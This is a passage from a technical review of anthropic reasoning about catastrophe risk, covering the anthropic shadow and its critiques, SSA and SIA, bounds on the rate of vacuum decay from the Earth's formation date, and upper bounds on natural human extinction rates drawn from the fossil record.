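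The ratio between the two figures is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows quickly as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. With P still at one half, the ratio is 1.5 if humans have an even chance of surviving and about 50 if their chance is one in a hundred. The ratio is also larger for rarer events. If Q is one in ten, it rises from 5.5 when P is one half to 9.9 when P is one in a hundred. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already published the model and the 5.5 figure, along with a proof that the survivors' figure can never exceed P.

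If Q is zero, no one survives the event, so no observer ever finds one in their past, and the ratio is infinite. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that past records can't reliably show how likely such an event is. On this view, even billions of years without one are no evidence that such events are rare.

### The hazards and the crater record

According to Ćirković and colleagues, the bias affects estimates of a hazard if it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, if its frequency is uncertain, and if most of the evidence about it comes from the Earth. They list four hazards that meet these conditions:

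- impacts by asteroids and comets
- supervolcanic eruptions
- nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, which are the most violent explosions that astronomers have detected
- extremely strong solar flares

Evidence from beyond the Earth reduces the bias. Astronomers can count supernovae in other galaxies, for example, whether or not anyone survived one here. A passing star or black hole could tear the Earth away from the Sun. Nobody would find such an event in their own past, but knowledge of the stars in our part of the galaxy provides an independent estimate of the risk. For asteroids, telescope searches now matter more than craters, which remain important mainly because telescopes might have missed a population of large, dark objects.

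Supervolcanoes are perhaps the clearest case, because the evidence about them is geological. They may have caused the mass extinction 251 million years ago, which killed up to 96 percent of species other than bacteria. The Toba eruption may have reduced the human population to about 1,000, although Ćirković calls this a speculative hypothesis.

Ćirković and colleagues also looked for the anthropic shadow in the Earth Impact Database, a catalogue of known craters. They plotted crater size against age and found almost no large, recent craters. The one clear exception was Chicxulub in Mexico, left by the impact that probably killed the dinosaurs about 66 million years ago. They think the plot may illustrate the effect. They point out that nobody could ever find the crater from a 100-kilometre object that hit the Earth in the last million years, so its absence doesn't mean that such impacts are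 vanishingly unlikely.

The plot is weak evidence for an anthropic shadow, because it would look much the same without one. If Chicxulub-scale impacts happened every 100 million years on average, there would be a 90 percent chance of none in the last ten million years. Erosion also removes small old craters faster than large ones, so the old craters that survive are larger on average.

Lunar craters could provide a test for this bias, since large impacts on the Moon would not have killed anyone on Earth. Participants in an online discussion of the paper, *Anthropic shadow or the dark dusk of disaster*, suggested comparing crater sizes on the Moon and Earth. If the size patterns match, there is probably little bias. But Ćirković and colleagues note that most large lunar craters date from an unusually heavy bombardment about four billion years ago, and that scientists can't yet date enough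 of the others precisely.

A selection effect could also make some catastrophes seem more common than they are. Ćirković argues that the Chicxulub impact had to be about the right size for humans to exist today. A larger one would have done too much damage, and a smaller one might have left the dinosaurs in place. If intelligent life needs occasional mass extinctions to evolve, observers will find them in their past even if they are rare on most planets. The Earth's record could then overstate the usual rate of moderate catastrophes while omitting the worst ones. Ćirković thinks scientists need to study other planetary systems to find out whether it does. The nearby star Tau Ceti, for instance, may have about ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun does.

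Some later work assumes that the anthropic shadow is a real source of bias. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that it usually shortens how long the Earth will remain habitable by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. Turchin worries more that a sterilizing catastrophe may be long overdue, so that even a small human action could set it off. This worry depends on the shadow being real.

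### Survival is also evidence

Thomas tests the idea on a long series of possible eruptions. Before each generation on Earth, a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, a member of the nth generation, knows Q but not P. The geological record shows him that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations so far. Since he exists, none was fatal. Should he now be confident that P is close to f?

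Thomas answers that he should if n is large, just as he could estimate the bias of a coin by tossing it many times. The argument has three parts:

1. Long survival is evidence that P is low.
2. Given that life has survived, an observed frequency of f is evidence that P is higher than f.
3. These two effects cancel, so the record as a whole supports a value of P close to f.

On his reading, Ćirković and colleagues focus on the second effect and overlook the first.

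The proof is short. Suppose P has some particular value p. The probability of exactly k eruptions in n generations is given by the binomial formula, which also gives the probability of k heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Each eruption spares life with probability q, so once we know that there were k eruptions, the probability that none was fatal is q^k. Multiplying the two gives

P(k eruptions, none fatal | p) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k,

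where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k generations out of n. The last factor, q^k, doesn't contain p. It is the same for every hypothesis about P, so it drops out of Bayes' theorem. Once Jack knows the number of eruptions, learning that none was fatal tells him nothing more about P. What remains is the likelihood for an ordinary coin, which is highest at p = k/n and becomes more sharply peaked as n grows.

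To see the cancellation, suppose there have been 11 generations and one eruption, and Q is 1/10. Jack compares the hypotheses that P is 1/2 and that P is 1/11.

| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |
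| One head in 11 tosses of a coin with this chance of heads | 0.54% | 39% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

The second row shows the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. If P is 1/2, survivors typically find that eruptions came before one generation in 11, so finding one eruption in 11 generations favours 1/2 over 1/11. But survival favours 1/11 much more strongly, and the combined odds are exactly the same as for the coin.

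The 5.5 figure is therefore the correct ratio between a known P and the eruption rate that survivors should expect to find. If P is known to be 1/2 and nobody died out, the expected rate is one in 11. But if P is unknown, multiplying an observed rate of one in 11 by 5.5 is not a valid way to estimate it.

Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how probable something was before the latest evidence. Suppose a test for a disease comes back negative for 1 percent of people who have it and for everyone who doesn't. A negative result is strong evidence of health, but a patient who was 99.9 percent likely to have the disease before the test is still about 91 percent likely to have it afterwards. Similarly, the observed frequency of eruptions may be strong evidence for a high P, but Jack's survival has already made a high P very improbable.

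A formula in *Anthropic Shadow* supports this. Ćirković and colleagues extend their model to several possible disasters, treating all values of a disaster's chance and deadliness as equally likely. Their likelihood has the same form as the one above, with deadliness in a separate factor. If two of four possible disasters happened, the expected chance of a disaster is 1/2, however deadly such disasters are.

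The same calculation applies to events that nobody could survive. Under these priors, if a thousand periods pass without such an event, its expected chance is 1 in 1,002 per period. The observed frequency of zero is probably too low, since the true chance can't be below zero. But as Thomas notes, the same would be true of the observed frequency of heads for a coin that had landed tails a thousand times in a row.

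The cancellation requires that P stay constant and that Jack's prior beliefs about how often eruptions happen not be linked to his beliefs about how deadly they are. If he thought planets with frequent eruptions also tended to have deadlier ones, he could learn something about both from his survival. But his survival would then be ordinary evidence about volcanoes, which a visitor from another planet could also use.

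Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) had made much the same argument with an example in which nobody dies. Suppose each catastrophe has some chance of permanently turning the sky green. People who still see a blue sky after a million years will have had fewer catastrophes than average, so they might think their record is biased. But a blue sky is also more likely if catastrophes are rare. The two effects cancel, so anyone who knows the number of past catastrophes can ignore the colour of the sky. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) similarly argues that reasoning about selection has no special connection with observers.

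### The net, the centenarians and the Martian

The anthropic shadow seems to matter because Jack could not have lived to see a fatal eruption, so he seems to learn nothing about how often they happen from never having seen one. Similarly, an angler whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only big ones.

Thomas replies that the catch is uninformative only because the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with the fish in the pond. Jack knows that there is an nth generation and that none of the eruptions before it was fatal. The second fact follows from the first, but the first is much more likely if fatal eruptions are rare.

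The comparison with survivorship bias, the error of treating survivors as typical of the group they came from, has the same weakness. Suppose David looks for ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this doesn't show that the diet is healthy, because he would have found some centenarians even if it were fairly bad for them. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be excellent evidence that it is healthy. Whether survival is informative depends on how David chose the people he looked at.

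Neither version exactly matches Jack's situation, so Thomas adds a second observer. Jill lives on Mars, which has its own series of generations and no risk of extinction. She belongs to the nth generation there and learns everything about Earth's history. Unlike Jack, she could have found that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she has no reason to think the record is biased and concludes that P is close to f.

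Jack and Jill both know that Jack is the nth Earthling and Jill is the nth Martian, how many eruptions there have been on Earth, and that none was fatal. The only difference in what they know is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Given the facts they share, each of them could only be one of these two people, whatever the value of P. Being Jack is therefore no more likely on one value of P than on another, so he should agree with her about P.

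Someone might object that Jack was bound to find that life had survived, whereas Jill had to discover it. Thomas replies that Jack also learned it by observation, because nobody knows from pure logic that they live on Earth or that there have been n generations there.

Another response is that survivors should treat their own survival as certain, because they could never have observed anything else. Crisford tests this with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is uninformative, the player should have no preference between the two guns in the next round. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a one in 1,000 chance. Jonas Moss, who had argued that survival is uninformative, gave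 up that argument after considering this version of the game.

Will Howard raised a related objection in an online discussion of Thomas's paper. In his example, each player repeatedly draws a ball from their own jar and puts it back, but dies if the ball is red. After an unknown number of rounds, the survivors must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 percent risk of death. Every survivor has seen only green balls, so after enough rounds they will all choose to draw again, even those whose jars contain many red balls, which looks like a predictable mistake.

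Howard withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Some survivors make a bad choice, but few people with dangerous jars live long enough to make it. Suppose half the jars are 50 percent red and the other half are 2 percent red. After five rounds, 97 percent of the survivors have the safer jars. Their average risk from another draw is 3.6 percent, so as a group they do better by drawing again than by accepting the 10 percent risk.

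### What the reply assumes about chance

The comparison with a coin depends on the Principal Principle, the rule that how strongly you believe something will happen should normally match its known chance. The proof works only if Jack and Jill apply this rule to eruptions. Doing so is less obviously justified than it seems, because eruptions affect how many Earthlings there will ever be.

Alternatively, we can match belief to chance at an earlier stage, for an imaginary version of Jill who knows how the world works but not who or when she is. Under SSA, learning that she is Jill then favours histories with few people. Fatal eruptions lead to such histories, so her probability for a fatal eruption would end up higher than its known chance. She can match her beliefs to the chances before or after she learns who she is, but not both, unless she also counts her existence as evidence, as under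 SIA.

Thomas thinks the rule should apply to people who know who they are, a view he developed in his earlier paper on the doomsday argument. He finds it strange to suppose that nobody could estimate a coin's bias without working out how the tosses might change the future population.

People who accept SSA but not SIA can reject this assumption. But if they do, Jill's estimate changes as well as Jack's, even though she could have found a dead planet where Earth's civilization used to be. So any disagreement with Thomas that arises this way can't be due to Jack's inability to observe his own extinction.

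### Two planets under SSA

SSA and SIA often give the same answer when there is only one inhabited planet. Jessica Taylor's *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023) uses the example of people who have lived through a cold war. Before accounting for their survival, they think it equally likely that the war had a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of ending humanity. A billion people live before the war and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. Under both rules, the survivors should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1. The rules disagree only if the possibilities consistent with the evidence have different total populations.

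They can with two planets, as in an example Lukas Finnveden gave in the discussion of Thomas's paper. Each planet has one observer in the first period. A catastrophe may strike either planet at the end of that period, and a planet that escapes has one more observer in the second. The risk is the same for both planets and is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10.

If you find yourself in the second period, the probability that the risk was 1/2 is 36 percent under SIA and 38.5 percent under SSA. The difference comes from the other planet, which you know nothing about. If the risk was high, a catastrophe has probably struck that planet, leaving fewer observers in total. You then make up a larger share of them, which is evidence of a high risk under SSA.

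The survivor is more pessimistic under SSA than under SIA, which looks like an anthropic shadow. But another participant, Trammell, pointed out that someone who accepts SSA is already more pessimistic in the first period, before there is any survival to explain. The table gives the probability that the risk is 1/2 in each period.

| | In the first period | In the second period |
|---|---|---|
| SIA, with one planet or two | 50% | 36% |
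| SSA, one planet | 58% | 36% |
| SSA, two planets | 57% | 38.5% |

The risk estimates are higher in the first period because of the doomsday argument. A high risk means fewer people in the second period, which makes it less surprising to be in the first. Surviving the first period removes this increase entirely if there is one planet, but only partly if there are two, because the fate of the other planet is still unknown.

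An anthropic shadow would make survival weaker evidence of safety than other events with the same chances. Suppose the chance of a dry day is 1/2 in a rainy climate and 9/10 elsewhere. A dry day then divides the odds that the climate is rainy by 1.8. With the same chances, surviving the catastrophe also divides the odds of the high risk by 1.8 under SIA. Under SSA with two planets, it divides them by 2.1, so survival is stronger evidence than the dry day. Trammell concluded that the disagreement is the doomsday argument in another form, and Finnveden found this convincing.

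The effect is also small. Even with a very large number of planets, the figure under SSA rises only to about 41 percent. The effect disappears if each planet independently has an even chance of being dangerous or safe, because with many planets, the survival of a particular one is then almost no evidence about the total population. The effect would also be negligible if there were many other observers whose numbers didn't depend on the catastrophes.

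A real anthropic shadow requires a much narrower reference class. Suppose a great many planets all face the same risk, and the class includes only people at the same stage of history as us. Somebody somewhere is then almost certain to reach that stage. Brewer and colleagues give the probability of at least one observer as 1 − (1 − x)^N, where x is the probability that observers arise at each of N sites. With a million sites, this is practically 1 whether x is one half or one in a thousand. Because everyone in the class is a survivor, surviving is no longer evidence of a low risk. In the example with 11 generations, only the second row of the table would count, and the odds would be 3.9 to 1 in favour of the higher rate.

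Ćirković and colleagues don't mention reference classes, and Crisford doubts that anyone could define this one outside a simple model. People "at the same stage" on other planets might be those whose planet is 4.5 billion years old, those whose planet has had life for 3.7 billion years, or those whose species has had language for 100,000 years.

Narrowing the reference class to escape the doomsday argument also creates a problem. Excluding people at later stages removes the reason to expect an early end, but excluding people at earlier stages as well introduces the anthropic shadow. Crisford points out that the anthropic shadow, like the doomsday argument, depends so heavily on the choice of class that it fails Bostrom's own test for sound arguments, even though Bostrom co-wrote *Anthropic Shadow*.

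## Vacuum decay and the late formation of the Earth

Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space. Physicists think that empty space can exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or solid, and its present state may not be the one with the lowest energy. If so, the present state is metastable, meaning it could last a very long time but might eventually change into a state with lower energy.

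Vacuum decay would start in a tiny bubble that grew at close to the speed of light. According to Hut's *Vacuum Stability*, the decay would release enormous amounts of energy and alter the particles that make up all known matter. Nobody would have any warning, because light from the bubble would arrive together with its wall (Kashyap, Mondal and colleagues, 2015, *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time*).

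This makes vacuum decay the hardest risk to estimate from our own survival. Astronomers could never see it happen elsewhere and live to report it, as they can with a supernova.

The Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, provides some reassurance because it implies that empty space is either stable or metastable, meaning that it could decay but is likely to last far longer than the present age of the universe. Which is true depends on the exact mass of the top quark, according to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026). *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) finds that current measurements can't rule out stability. If empty space is metastable, *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (2024) puts the decay rate at about 10^-871 bubbles per billion years in a cube of space 3.3 billion light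 years across.

However, these calculations assume that no undiscovered particles affect the result. Kashyap and colleagues point out that an unknown heavy particle could make decay arbitrarily fast while barely affecting anything physicists can measure at lower energies. A limit based on observation would not depend on having the right theory.

### Cosmic rays and particle accelerators

In *How stable is our vacuum?*, the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees (1983) asked whether a future particle accelerator might trigger vacuum decay. Accelerators could eventually produce collisions more energetic than any that happen naturally on Earth. But cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, also collide with each other far from Earth. Hut and Rees estimated that about 100,000 such collisions with energies of at least 10^11 GeV had happened in our past light cone, the region of space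 and time from which light could have reached us by now. That energy is roughly 100 million times what accelerators could reach in 1983. If any of those collisions had triggered vacuum decay, the bubble would already have destroyed us, so they concluded that the risk from accelerators was negligible.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues applied the argument to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven in New York. They estimated that 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei at similar energies had happened in our past light cone, while the collider would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in its lifetime. That gave an upper limit of 2 × 10^-36 on the chance that iron collisions at the machine would cause vacuum decay. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so the limit for gold was weaker, at 2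 × 10^-26.

Tegmark and Bostrom accept that these collisions happen far more often in nature than in physicists' experiments, but they object to the inference that the natural collisions must be safe because we are still here. They argue that our survival can't rule out even the hypothesis that vacuum decay typically sterilizes a region of space every 10,000 years. If that were true, we would have been extraordinarily lucky so far and would have very poor prospects.

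Physicists continued to rely on the inference. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) argues from "the continued existence of the Universe" that neither cosmic rays nor the Large Hadron Collider can produce dangerous bubbles.

The comparison with cosmic rays has another limitation. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023) concludes that cosmic rays could not have triggered the kind of decay that the Standard Model allows, because triggering it would require many particles to collide at once. If so, the fact that cosmic rays have done no harm is not evidence that processes involving many particles are safe.

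### Planets and stars that survived

People also worried that an accelerator might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Tegmark and Bostrom estimate how often these disasters happen naturally by looking at objects whose destruction would not have harmed us.

None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter in the past 4.6 billion years. We would know if one had, because its gravity would still affect the orbits of the others. Humans could have evolved whether or not Mars had collapsed, so its survival is evidence that such events are rare.

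This reasoning fails if the fates of the planets are linked. A collapsing Mars might throw out particles that then destroyed the Earth, in which case we could only ever find Mars intact. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore add evidence from further away. Astronomers have watched planets pass in front of other stars, which shows that those planets have not imploded. Many stars have survived for more than 10 billion years, even though a star would capture dangerous particles more easily than a planet would. If the destruction spread from star to star at less than the speed of light, we would see dark spheres in the sky before it reached us.

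None of these tests works for vacuum decay, because it spreads at the speed of light. Tegmark and Bostrom use the age of the Earth instead.

### The Earth's date of formation

The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, and many habitable planets probably formed earlier. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would have lasted long enough for a planet to form as late as ours did. Most observers would then live on planets that formed early, and we would be unlikely to find ourselves on one that formed late.

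Write τ for 1/μ, the average time between sterilizing events at a given place, so that a region's chance of lasting for a time t is e^(−t/τ). If habitable planets form at a rate f(t) when the universe has age t, the formation dates that observers find follow the distribution

P(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ).

Tegmark and Bostrom take f(t) from simulations that include the build-up of heavy elements and the effects of supernovae and gamma-ray bursts.

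The formula doesn't include the time observers need to evolve, which nobody knows. Suppose τ is 1 billion years, and compare a planet that forms 5 billion years after the Big Bang with one that forms at 9.1 billion years. The later planet's region has to survive an extra 4.1 billion years before the planet forms, which makes its survival about 60 times less likely. If observers then take 4.6 billion years to evolve, each planet, once formed, has a 1 percent chance of lasting that long. If they take 2 billion years, each has a 14 percent chance. Either way, the early planet is about 60 times as likely to survive until it has observers.

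In general, if observers appear a time s after their planet forms, the region has to survive for t + s, and

e^(−(t + s)/τ) = e^(−t/τ) × e^(−s/τ).

The factor containing s is the same for early and late planets, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This is still true if s varies from planet to planet, as long as it doesn't depend on when the planet formed.

Tegmark and Bostrom then calculate how likely an observer would be to find a formation date at least as late as the Earth's. They conclude that τ is above 2.5 billion years at 95 percent confidence, above 1.6 billion at 99 percent and above 1.1 billion at 99.9 percent. The 95 percent limit means that if τ were less than 2.5 billion years, an observer would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding such a late date. This is different from a 95 percent probability that τ is above 2.5 billion years, which would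 depend on a prior.

They also conclude that a natural catastrophe is "highly unlikely" to annihilate life on Earth in the next billion years, but their limits are too weak to show this. If τ were 1.1 billion years, the chance of a sterilizing event in the next billion years would be 60 percent. The limits are much more reassuring over shorter periods. For the same τ, the chance in the next century would be about one in 11 million.

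Tegmark and Bostrom estimate that errors in the planet-formation model could change the results by about 20 percent, and that variations in the catastrophe rate would change them by around 10 percent. It is also uncertain whether early planets were as likely as later ones to produce observers. If early planets were less likely to, Earth's late formation would be less surprising even with frequent catastrophes, and the limits would be weaker.

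### Catastrophes that let new planets form

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) first published the argument in *Nature* on 8 December 2005, in *Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?* There they applied the limit from the Earth's formation date to any natural catastrophe that caused permanent sterilization.

This was too broad, because the formation date is informative only if the catastrophe also prevents new planets from forming. If strangelets destroyed planets one at a time and left the surrounding gas unharmed, a planet that formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang would not have had to survive anything before that date. Like an early planet, it would only have to last until its observers evolved. The factor e^(−t/τ) would disappear, and observers would find the same range of formation dates however often planets were destroyed.

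The physicist Adrian Kent posted *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) on 16 December but withdrew it two days later, promising a revised version. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, dated the same day as the withdrawal, thanks Kent, among others, for spotting loopholes in the first version. The extended version uses the formation date only for vacuum decay, which would destroy the whole region and everything that might have formed there. For black holes and strangelets, it relies on the surviving planets and stars. The supplement to the *Nature* version had already made part of this distinction by applying the formation-date limit to black holes and strangelets only if they set off a chain reaction.

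The extended paper still gives one overall limit of about one catastrophe per billion years, because vacuum decay is the case with the weakest evidence. It also lists annihilation by hostile robots that colonize space. The same restriction applies to them, since the Earth's formation date is evidence against such robots only if they would stop new observers from evolving wherever they had been.

### Using all the evidence

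Thomas, who argues that survival is ordinary evidence of a low risk, thinks Tegmark and Bostrom's correction is unnecessary. They take as given that observers evolved and calculate only how much evidence the Earth's late formation adds. But observers could evolve here only because no bubble arrived in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, which is much more likely if vacuum decay is rare.

Thomas therefore uses the probability in this model of everything we know about the Earth's history, including the date when the Earth formed, the time observers took to evolve and the absence of vacuum decay up to now. Only the last of these depends on τ, so the likelihood is proportional to e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years. Setting this factor to 5 percent gives a lower limit on τ of about 4.5 billion years, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion. The table extends the comparison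 to their other two thresholds.

| Threshold | Limit on τ from the formation date | Limit on τ from survival since the Big Bang | Chance of surviving this long at the formation-date limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years | 1 in 240 |
| 1% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years | 1 in 5,200 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years | 1 in 260,000 |

The last column shows why dropping the correction gives a stronger limit. With a τ of 2.5 billion years, an observer would have a 5 percent chance of finding a formation date as late as the Earth's, but only one region in 240 would have lasted until now. Tegmark and Bostrom's method doesn't use the second figure. Thomas's method also needs no model of planet formation, so errors in such a model can't affect it.

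Whether to count survival depends on the rules for reasoning as a random observer. Tegmark and Bostrom divide by the number of inhabited planets that each value of τ would leave, as SSA requires when there are many planets. SIA requires multiplying by the same number, which cancels the division and gives Thomas's likelihood. Someone who accepts SSA but not SIA can therefore keep the weaker limits. These limits also depend on the reference class, but they disappear only if that class excludes observers whose planets formed at other times, which would be a strange choice.

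*Cosmological Aspects of Higgs Vacuum Metastability* (2018) proposes a different way to avoid the selection effect: waiting another year to see whether a bubble arrives. The resulting limit on the rate at which bubbles form is more than three billion times weaker than the one from the whole history of the universe. It still rules out nearly as many possible masses for the top quark and the Higgs boson, because the rate depends so strongly on those masses. But only survivors can check the result at the end of the year, so anyone who thinks the past 13.7 billion years are uninformative needs a reason to treat the next year differently.

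### A risk that grows with time

If bubbles form at a constant rate in each volume of space, the risk at any one place increases as the universe ages, because bubbles have had time to arrive from further away. The physicist Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to Tegmark and Bostrom that for most of the universe's history, the chance of surviving to time t would then be e^(−(t/τ)^4). Late planets would be at an even greater disadvantage than under the constant risk assumed in the calculations so far, so the Earth's late formation would be stronger evidence against frequent decay.

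With the fourth power, the time observers need to evolve no longer cancels out, because e^(−((t + s)/τ)^4) does not split into separate factors for t and s. Leaving it out is still cautious, because a longer evolution time puts late planets at a greater disadvantage.

The growing risk also makes our past a less reliable guide to the future. Kashyap and colleagues calculate that the present risk of vacuum decay is about 3.7 times its past average, and that it will eventually level off at about 56 times that average. At Thomas's 5 percent threshold, the average time to decay would be about 1.2 billion years at today's rate and 80 million years at the final rate, both very long compared with human history.

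Humanity could improve its chances by spreading out, because the expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant galaxies so far apart that no single bubble can reach them all. Kashyap and colleagues find that if two settlements face independent risks, the expected time until both are destroyed is 1.5 times the life expectancy of one. With three settlements, the factor would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.8.

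### Accelerators and other technology

Tegmark and Bostrom use their limit on natural catastrophes to replace the step in Hut and Rees's argument that they reject. They take from the Brookhaven review an estimate that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators. If natural events happen at most once in a billion years, the annual risk from accelerators is at most

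10^-9 × 10^-3 = 10^-12.

The factor of 1,000 is very cautious for vacuum decay. Jaffe and colleagues' figures for iron imply that natural collisions in our past light cone have outnumbered the Brookhaven collider's by a factor of more than 10^26 per year.

This method works for accelerators only because cosmic rays have been causing the same kind of collisions for billions of years. Nuclear weapons, engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology have no natural counterpart, and Tegmark and Bostrom say their limits do not apply to these technologies. The limits also do not cover natural disasters that could kill every human without permanently sterilizing the planet.

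## What 200,000 years of survival shows about extinction rates

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use how long humans have already survived to estimate the risk of extinction from all natural causes. This method accounts for any hazards nobody has thought of, which adding up the risks from known hazards would miss. They conclude that the risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

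### From survival to a bound

If the extinction rate μ is constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of one in a million per year, a species has an 82 percent chance of lasting the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. At one in 10,000 per year, the chance is one in 485 million.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare each rate with a very low one, one in 100 million per year, at which a species would have a 99.8 percent chance of lasting this long. The relative likelihood of a rate is the chance of surviving at that rate divided by the chance at the low rate. Because the low rate makes survival almost certain, the relative likelihood is practically equal to e^(−μt). It falls to a threshold L when

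μ = ln(1/L) / t.

For "probably", the threshold is one in ten. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, and dividing that by 200,000 years gives a bound of 1 in 87,000 per year. For "almost certainly", the threshold is one in a million. The logarithm is then 13.8 and the bound is 1 in 14,500, which the paper rounds to 1 in 14,000.

The probability that the rate is higher than the bound depends on the prior as well as the relative likelihood, so a relative likelihood of one in ten does not always mean a 10 percent probability. The probability would be 10 percent for someone who started out thinking every rate equally likely, but only 0.6 percent for someone who gave equal probability to every order of magnitude from one in 100 million upwards. Thomas notes that someone with a strong enough prior in favour of high rates could still believe the rate is high.

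These figures are upper bounds, not estimates, and the true rate could be far lower. The probability of surviving t years, e^(−μt), rises as the extinction rate μ falls, so the rate that best fits an unbroken record of survival is zero. The bound of 1 in 87,000 a year is about 1 in 870 per century. Toby Ord, who worked on the calculation, told the Future of Life Institute that natural risks should be lower than about 1 in 1,000 per century.

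The bounds assume only that natural risks are no higher now than they were for our ancestors. The risks have probably fallen, since there are now billions of people, and a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all of them across a wide range of environments, as *Extinction of the human species* points out.

### Which ancestors to count

The longer the record, the lower the bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give results for four starting dates, shown here as annual probabilities:

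| Start of the record | Years ago | Probably below | Almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,500 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 22,800 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 42,600 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 145,000 |

The Ethiopian fossils are older than scientists once thought. In *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* (2022), Vidal, Lane and colleagues matched the volcanic ash above the fossils to an eruption about 233,000 years ago, give or take 22,000 years. If we start from 233,000 years ago, the bounds in the first row become 1 in 101,000 and 1 in 17,000.

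Better dating can't settle the matter completely, because our species has no sharp beginning. According to *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution*, fossils that arguably resemble *Homo sapiens* first appear between 300,000 and 243,000 years ago, at sites as far apart as South Africa, Morocco and Ethiopia. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) describes fossils from Casablanca that are about 773,000 years old and have both primitive features and some features of later *Homo sapiens*. It also cites genetic evidence that our last common ancestor with the Neanderthals lived between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago. The starting date therefore depends on which ancestors we count, and that choice can change the bound by a factor of ten.

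Starting earlier makes the bound look stronger, but it also introduces a bias if we use only the record of *Homo*, the branch that survived. Two million years ago, *Homo erectus* shared part of South Africa with another relative of ours, *Paranthropus robustus*. Nield (2026), in *New Fossil Confirms a Human Ancestor Appeared 200,000 Years Earlier Than Expected*, reports that *Paranthropus* outnumbered *Homo erectus* by more than ten to one among the fossils at one site, yet *Paranthropus* died out.

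Every living species has an unbroken line of ancestors going back roughly 3.7 billion years. Putting that figure into the formula would give a "probable" bound of 1 in 1.6 billion a year, even though more than 99 percent of all species have gone extinct. The line is so long because it branched many times and we trace only the branches that lasted. The two-million-year bound has a milder form of this bias, so it is a less secure bound for a single species than those based on *Homo sapiens* alone.

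### How long it takes to become an observer

Early humans could not have dated fossils or calculated extinction rates, so a species that studies its own past may always find that it has already survived a long time, even if most species like it go extinct early.

To measure this possible bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add a waiting time, S, between the origin of a species and the point when it can collect and analyse data on its own survival. They call this ability "observerhood", and it need not involve consciousness. If T is the species' total lifetime, the adjusted likelihood is

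P(T > t | T > S, μ),

which is the chance that a species lasts more than t years, given that it becomes an observer before dying out. They try four models of the waiting time:

- One step has the same chance of happening every year, like a lucky mutation that makes complex language possible.
- One step becomes more likely over time, perhaps because a growing population speeds up cultural change.
- Several steps have to happen in order, each with a constant chance per year.
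- The wait always lasts exactly τ years.

In the first model, if the step has an annual chance of θ, the adjusted likelihood works out as

e^(−μt) × [1 + μ(1 − e^(−θt))/θ].

The correction, in square brackets, grows as the step becomes slower but never exceeds 1 + μt. At an extinction rate of one in 10,000 per year and a t of 200,000 years, that limit is 21, so even the slowest possible step raises the likelihood only from one in 485 million to one in 23 million.

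The table shows the resulting bounds for a 200,000-year record.

| Wait before observerhood | Probably below | Almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,500 |
| One step, 20,000 years on average | 1 in 79,000 | 1 in 13,600 |
| One step, 200,000 years on average | 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 12,300 |
| One extremely slow step | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
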